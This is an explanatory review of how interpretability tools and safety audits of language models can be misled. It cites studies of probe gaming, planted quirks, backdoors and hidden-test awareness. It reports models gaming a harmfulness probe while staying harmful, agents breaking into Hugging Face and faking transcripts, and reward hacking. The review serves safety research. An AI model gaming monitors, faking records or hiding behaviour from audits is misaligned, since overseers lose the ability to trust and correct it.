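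Training against a fixed harmfulness probe reduced the loss to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. This is a clear case of metric gaming, although new probes could still detect harmfulness. When the researchers kept updating the probe, the models became much less harmful.

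The same method made a reasoning model more honest. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its answers remained coherent. The test measured whether the model's answers under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs.

The models trained against harmfulness behaved more strangely, explicitly refusing at most 1% of harmful requests and garbling many of their other answers. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish. The probe penalized harmful content but gave no information about what a good answer would look like.

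New linear probes worked nearly as well on models trained with updated probes as on the same models before training. Their AUC for harmfulness was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 for the original models, and for dishonesty it was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99. In this setting, updating the probe did not cause the damage Nanda feared.

However, the main test used held-out examples from the data sets the probes were trained on, not new answers from the trained models. It shows that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but it is weaker evidence that a new probe would detect misbehavior by one of these models.

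## How could training for interpretability mislead a safety audit, and which checks would show it?

Safety auditors have mostly relied on what a model writes, including its reasoning before an answer, but this is becoming a weaker guide. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining neural networks completely. Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding out why incidents happened.

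*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model, one trained to turn an activation into a short text description and the other trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Initial training on text summaries and a separate penalty keep the descriptions readable, but no part of the objective measures whether they are true.

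An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The team could check that explanation against the data. Another finding was that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without mentioning it. Nobody can check such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. Signs of the belief were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

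People outside the company may have much less to work with. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the written report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews. A reviewer with only the written report would have to take any interpretability score in it on trust.

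Some investigations don't use a model's internals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not query the main model involved. The agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. This is a good reason to read internals, provided the readings are reliable.

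### What an audit might conclude from a score

Auditors could use an interpretability score to support several kinds of claim, each of which can be false even when the score is high and the model isn't deceptive.

| Claim | Score behind it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| We understand most of what the model does | Share of its outputs that readable parts explain | The unexplained share includes a rare, dangerous behaviour |
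| The model has no hidden goal | No active feature has a worrying label | The goal has no label, or has a misleading one |
| The model did this because of a phrase in the prompt | How well a description matches the activations | The model represents the phrase, but something else caused the behaviour |
| Our monitor will catch cheating | A probe's accuracy on known cases | New kinds of cheating produce different activations |

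Companies already make claims about monitors. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating for reward and that probes detect it.

### One prompt in 10,000

Suppose the readable parts of a model explain 95% of its output on every ordinary prompt. On one prompt in 10,000, the model does something dangerous, and the readable parts explain none of it. The average is then

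$$0.9999 \times 95\% + 0.0001 \times 0\% = 94.99\%$$

The reported figure, rounded to one decimal place, would be 95.0% with or without the dangerous behaviour. But a model that answers a million prompts a day would show that behaviour about 100 times daily.

Choosing between models by their average score could make this worse. Suppose the readable parts of one model explain 95% of ordinary outputs and 95% of the rare behaviour. A second training run produces a model whose readable parts explain 95.02% of ordinary outputs and none of the rare behaviour. The second model wins with an average of 95.01%. Training that maximizes the average would also favour the second model.

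Testing on more prompts helps only if the auditor looks at the scores of individual prompts as well as the average. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one case of the behaviour, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The auditor could then sort the prompts by how much the readable parts explain and inspect the lowest scores, where the rare case would appear at 0%. This check takes little effort, but it fails if the score for that prompt is wrong. For instance, leakage could make a hidden computation appear to come from a named concept.

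Developers are concerned about rare behaviours. An Anthropic system card from April 2026 highlights "rare, highly-capable reckless actions" at the start of its alignment assessment. Current tools can leave out a lot. The natural language autoencoders captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so their descriptions missed 20–40%. The missing part may be unimportant, but we can't tell that from the percentage alone.

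### Labels and seeds

A neuron's label can pass almost every check and still be wrong on the rare inputs that matter in a safety audit. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The label "Colorado" would do well in a test on ordinary text, because few passages would activate the other mode. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier evidence that a neuron's explanation changes with the data set used to write it, so labels that hold in everyday conversations may fail on the strange prompts that attackers write.

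Natural language autoencoders make a related mistake. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an autoencoder might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are false, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across neighbouring tokens. They took this into account when reading the descriptions, but someone who searched thousands of descriptions for a particular name or plan could easily be misled.

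The random seed matters most for claims that something is absent, because a sparse autoencoder trained with another seed might have found a deception feature that the first one missed. Training the model itself for interpretability adds a second source of chance, since two runs could reach the same score even if a rare behaviour passes through readable parts in only one of the two models.

### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

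Researchers test auditing tools on "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a tool's success depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

The experiment used 61 models, based on the small open models OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks. Some repeated false facts about baking, such as that a cake needs a quarter cup of vanilla extract, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the subject was military.

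Three of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or direct preference optimization (DPO). Three more do the same with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh is more realistic because it adds the quirk during the model's original preference training, where the changed or added examples make up less than 2.5% of the data.

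A quirk that appears more often should be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The baking models, for example, repeated a false fact in roughly 30% of their answers about cakes. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average.

The study then compared four techniques for finding the quirks:

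- An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering exaggerates the difference between the activations of the altered model and the original, and an AI investigator guesses the quirk from the text that results.
- The logit lens lists the words that an activation favours.
- The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for changes between layers, so that it works better in early ones.

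The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but left them out of the main results because they gave little valid signal.

They also trained 96 "students" to imitate the text of models that already had a quirk, a process called distillation. Each student was built on a different base model from its teacher's. The table shows how often an AI investigator that didn't know the quirk identified it using an activation oracle.

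| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Original preference training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The realistic method gave close to the lowest scores for both oracles and steering in every comparison. No other ranking of the methods held across quirks, techniques and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which should have hidden the quirk better, clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Results differed even between two sets of training data for the same submarine quirk.

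This is strong evidence that a tool's success rate on one model organism can't be assumed to hold for other models. The researchers had matched how strongly the models showed their quirks, so that could not explain the differences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces because its data have an unnatural style, and that a student model doesn't inherit this style from its teacher. But they tested only small models with harmless quirks, and larger models might hide a dangerous behaviour in other ways.

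Nobody had trained the models in this study to be interpretable, so it can't show whether such training makes quirks easier or harder to find. It still gives developers a reason to retest their tools after adding a sparsity penalty or concept labels. Developers may also lose some useful evidence, because the study's best results generally came from comparing the altered model with the original, and a model trained for interpretability from the start has no ordinary version to compare it with.

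### Do the tools help predict behaviour?

Researchers know the cause of a quirk they planted, but not the cause of most of a model's unexpected behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used experiments to find such causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function that returns random numbers between 2 and 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The error came from the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

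The researchers automated this process, mostly with prompts from real conversations. An investigator looked for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. The researchers used these results to write claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept true claims only if the change was at least 50 points, and false ones only if it was 15 points or less.

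Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions, it could also query one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tried, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was qualitatively the same with a second target model and with two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, but it did not succeed.

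The tools nearly always described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases where a claim's edit did change the behaviour. In the program example, a tool might correctly report that the model represents "maximum" and "range", but the predictor would still have to guess whether the names caused the error. A score for how well the descriptions match the activations would not detect this problem.

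The result conflicts with earlier audits in which the same kinds of tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. For example, a model with a secret word may represent the word in a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. This doesn't work when the cause of the behavior is already in the prompt, because the model would be expected to represent it anyway.

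The test has limits, but it is still the most relevant evidence on whether these tools improve legibility, because it scores them by whether they help someone predict new behaviour. It included only tools that read activations without changing anything, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. In practice, an auditor who can edit prompts doesn't need a tool to predict the effect of an edit.

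Tools can also help an auditor find possible explanations, which the auditor then checks another way, as with the Russian replies. But Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tools add even for this purpose. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

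### Auditing with neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether auditors could use a model's own neurons instead of a separate tool. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons for each topic using the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions, and the words they make more likely in the output. This required no labelled examples or extra training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

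Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, in some cases from the weights alone. The fine-tuned models had backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off), broad misbehaviour that emerged from narrow training, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

Neurons have an advantage over the features a sparse autoencoder learns, because two auditors who examine the same model will find the same neurons, while the features can vary with the autoencoder's random seed. But these audits had both of the conditions that made quirks easier to find in the 61-model study: researchers had planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, and the original model was available for comparison. We don't yet know how well neurons would reveal a behaviour that developed during ordinary training.

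Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models did worse on a test of that knowledge, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An audit based on the test score alone would have overstated how much knowledge the methods had removed. Looking at the neurons helped reveal the problem.

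### Has training for interpretability misled a real audit?

None of these studies or audits reports that a model trained to be interpretable misled a safety audit. The risk is inferred from failures in smaller experiments, and training for interpretability may make most audits more accurate.

An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes fairly close to showing the problem. They trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, using explanations from the earlier investigations, and then tested whether the new explanations helped a different model predict the effects of edits to a prompt. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones did worse because they were misled by specific, confident predictions in the explanations that were often wrong. However, the experiment covered only written explanations, and did not involve a safety audit or training to make the models' internals readable.

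Training the same models to answer simple yes-or-no questions about the effect of an edit worked much better. They became about as accurate as Opus 4.8, including on prompts from a new source. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so they had probably learned from the examples without using special access to their own internals.

### Checks an auditor could run

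A score means little without a baseline. Random transformers can match trained ones on description scores, so an auditor should run the same tool on a copy of the model with random weights. Szablewski and colleagues used a different baseline, checking how often evidence from a model with one quirk would have counted as evidence for another quirk. Many of their logit lens results were no better than that baseline. Baselines reveal scores that reflect the text or the scoring method instead of what the model learned, but they can't reveal an omission, because a trained model could easily beat the baseline while the computation behind a rare behaviour remains unreadable.

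Auditors can also repeat the analysis with different seeds. They can often retrain a tool, but usually not a large model. Disagreement between runs is a clear warning, but agreement is harder to interpret, as it was for VAEs. Szablewski and colleagues trained the baking models with the data in three different orders and got similar scores each time. But the tools did poorly on that quirk in general, which may be the main reason the scores were similar.

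Planting known behaviours in a model tests the whole audit, including the people and the procedure. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its auditing methods can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, but a subtle saboteur would be a harder test. Such tests should include several training methods and distilled models, because the choice of training method can greatly change the result. Even an audit that finds all of 20 planted behaviours could have a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to behaviours like the planted ones.

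If the developer adds a quirk by ordinary fine-tuning after training a model to be interpretable, the audit can't show whether that training would have pushed the quirk out of the readable parts. A better test would put the quirk into the data before the interpretability training begins.

Interventions test whether the readable parts do what their labels suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description that suggested Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed it to refer to a mouse, and added the resulting change in activation to the model. The model then avoided "rabbit" about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model uses, though incompletely. The opposite intervention is more useful for finding omissions: an auditor would hold all the named parts constant, change everything else, and see whether the output changes.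 A change would show that the unnamed parts matter. Neither intervention will find a behaviour that occurs only on prompts the auditor never tries.

Testing a model with tools that weren't used in training can reveal metric gaming. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risk of "Goodharting" in training. But McGrath acknowledges that separate tools can fail together. The activation oracle, natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoder work differently, yet none helped predict the effects of changing a prompt. An auditor who took their agreement as confirmation could be mistaking a shared error for independent evidence.

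The most direct check is to ask people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the interpretability tool. If the tool doesn't improve their predictions, its score doesn't measure legibility for that task. Karvonen and colleagues had AI models make the predictions, so a similar study with people would be valuable. It should include skilled auditors, because explanations that help a weak predictor can mislead a strong one. It should also test prompts on which the readable parts explain unusually little, because a study of only typical prompts would probably miss a case that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.
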